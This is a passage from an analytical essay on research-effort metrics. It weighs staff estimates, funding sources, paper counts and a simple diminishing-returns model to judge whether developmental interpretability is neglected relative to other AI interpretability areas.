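$$\left(1 - \frac{11}{202}\right)^{19} \approx 0.35.$$

Finding none would therefore not be surprising. The chance of finding none would fall below 5 per cent only with a sample of at least 54 papers, or more if the true share is lower. The same caution applies to the absence of SLT from the titles in Anthropic's feed, and Anthropic may also have unpublished work on SLT.

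### Staff estimates

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, so *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also estimates how many full-time researchers work in each area. Some of its estimates are below, with each area's number of outputs and whether the review names a frontier lab as a funder.

| Area | Full-time researchers | Outputs | Frontier lab named as funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
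| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 | No funders given |
| SAEs and related methods | 50–100 | 44 | Yes |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 | Yes |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 20–100 | 15 | Yes |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 | No |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 | Yes |
| Developmental interpretability | 10–50 | 14 | No |
| Causal abstraction | 10–30 | 3 | Yes |

The 14 areas add up to between 384 and 934 people. Developmental interpretability could make up 1 to 12 per cent of that total, which is too wide a range to establish its relative size.

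The total is doubtful. The review gives the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people for both pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability", so it may count one group twice. The team spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The review doesn't estimate how many people work on benchmarks or critiques, who are spread across the other areas.

The number of papers in an area is a poor guide to how many people work in it. By these estimates, pragmatic interpretability has at least as many people as causal abstraction, and perhaps several times as many, but the same number of outputs. SAEs have 44 outputs from perhaps 50 to 100 people. Some areas produce many short papers, while others produce a few large ones or work that authors classify under another heading.

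Staff estimates by company would be more relevant to the neglect claim, but the review doesn't provide them for interpretability. It puts safety teams at under 5 per cent of staff at each of five AI companies. Interpretability teams are only part of those safety teams, and the figure doesn't separate employees who build SAEs from those who test them.

### Money by research area

Funding figures are even scarcer. The review names funders but doesn't give amounts, and its entry for SAEs and related methods begins "everyone, roughly". It lists a frontier lab as a funder of nine of the 14 areas and gives no funders for two. For the other three (developmental interpretability, data attribution and the geometry of representations), it names only outside funders.

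That pattern fits the other evidence that labs haven't paid for SLT, but the review's lists of funders aren't reliable enough to prove it. The entry for developmental interpretability lists Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds but omits Open Philanthropy, which had become a major funder of Timaeus by then. For data attribution, the review lists only academic groups as funders, but it also lists Roger Grosse as a researcher and places him at Anthropic. If Anthropic pays him to do this research, it is funding the work even without a recorded grant.

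The conference tracker has a similar limitation. It found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Acknowledgements are reasonable evidence of which charities support published research. But they don't give amounts, and employees seldom thank their employer for a salary, so acknowledgements can't be used to compare charities with companies.

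Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals mainly shows what one large funder wanted. Interpretability benchmarks were one of 21 areas sharing $40 million. The published total isn't broken down by area, and the funder had no reason to give each an equal share of about $1.9 million. A single award can also make such figures obsolete. Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution is up to four times as large as the 2025 programme, although it also covers subjects other than SLT.

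Commercial investment is another source of funding. Goodfire, the company that applies mechanistic interpretability for clients, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. The round was bigger than Open Philanthropy's entire programme. Through it, a frontier lab paid for interpretability research outside the company, and a count of papers or grants would miss that funding. But investors expect a return, so this money is more likely to go to methods with paying customers than to a public benchmark or a theory of training.

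### From a count to evidence of neglect

A low count could mean that a company does the work without publishing it. Delaney and Guest thought this less likely for mechanistic interpretability than for research on resisting attacks, where publication can help the attackers, but they note that researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, which could reflect either less research or less publishing. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards (the long documents that accompany new models), which Strauss and colleagues excluded.

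Paper counts also don't measure compute. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope took more compute than most researchers outside industry could get, while Korznikov and colleagues could train each SAE for their null tests on one graphics processor, yet each project counts as one paper. Measured by compute, companies would probably account for a much larger share of interpretability than in any of these counts, and most of that share would be work on SAEs. That wouldn't show that there were too few critiques, because a good critique can take little compute.

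Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it doesn't account for their quality. In the comments on his post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that counting isn't a good strategy. His impression was that research outside the labs had probably done more for safety in total. Assessing the neglect claim requires this kind of judgement, but Greenblatt gave no figures, and he was discussing safety research in general, not interpretability.

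Even a perfect measure of past work wouldn't show what an extra researcher would add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of a research direction grows with the logarithm of its staff $n$, so that each new person adds less than the one before. If $v$ measures how promising the direction is, one more person adds about

$$\frac{d}{dn}\,(v \log n) = \frac{v}{n}.$$

The middle of the review's ranges is 150 people for reverse engineering and 30 for developmental interpretability. With those numbers, an extra person would do more good in developmental interpretability if it is at least a fifth as promising as reverse engineering. But the ranges also allow 100 and 50 people, which raises the threshold to a half, or 200 and 10, which lowers it to a twentieth. Better staff counts would narrow that range, but they wouldn't settle how promising developmental interpretability is. Informed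 people such as Gleave, Kosoy and Nanda have disagreed about that for reasons unrelated to how many people work on it.

The assumption of steadily diminishing returns may also be wrong. Work on a theory that takes years to learn might produce little until enough people know the theory to check and extend each other's work, so the tenth researcher could add more than the first. By contrast, once one good benchmark exists, a second may add little unless it tests something new, even if few people work on benchmarks.
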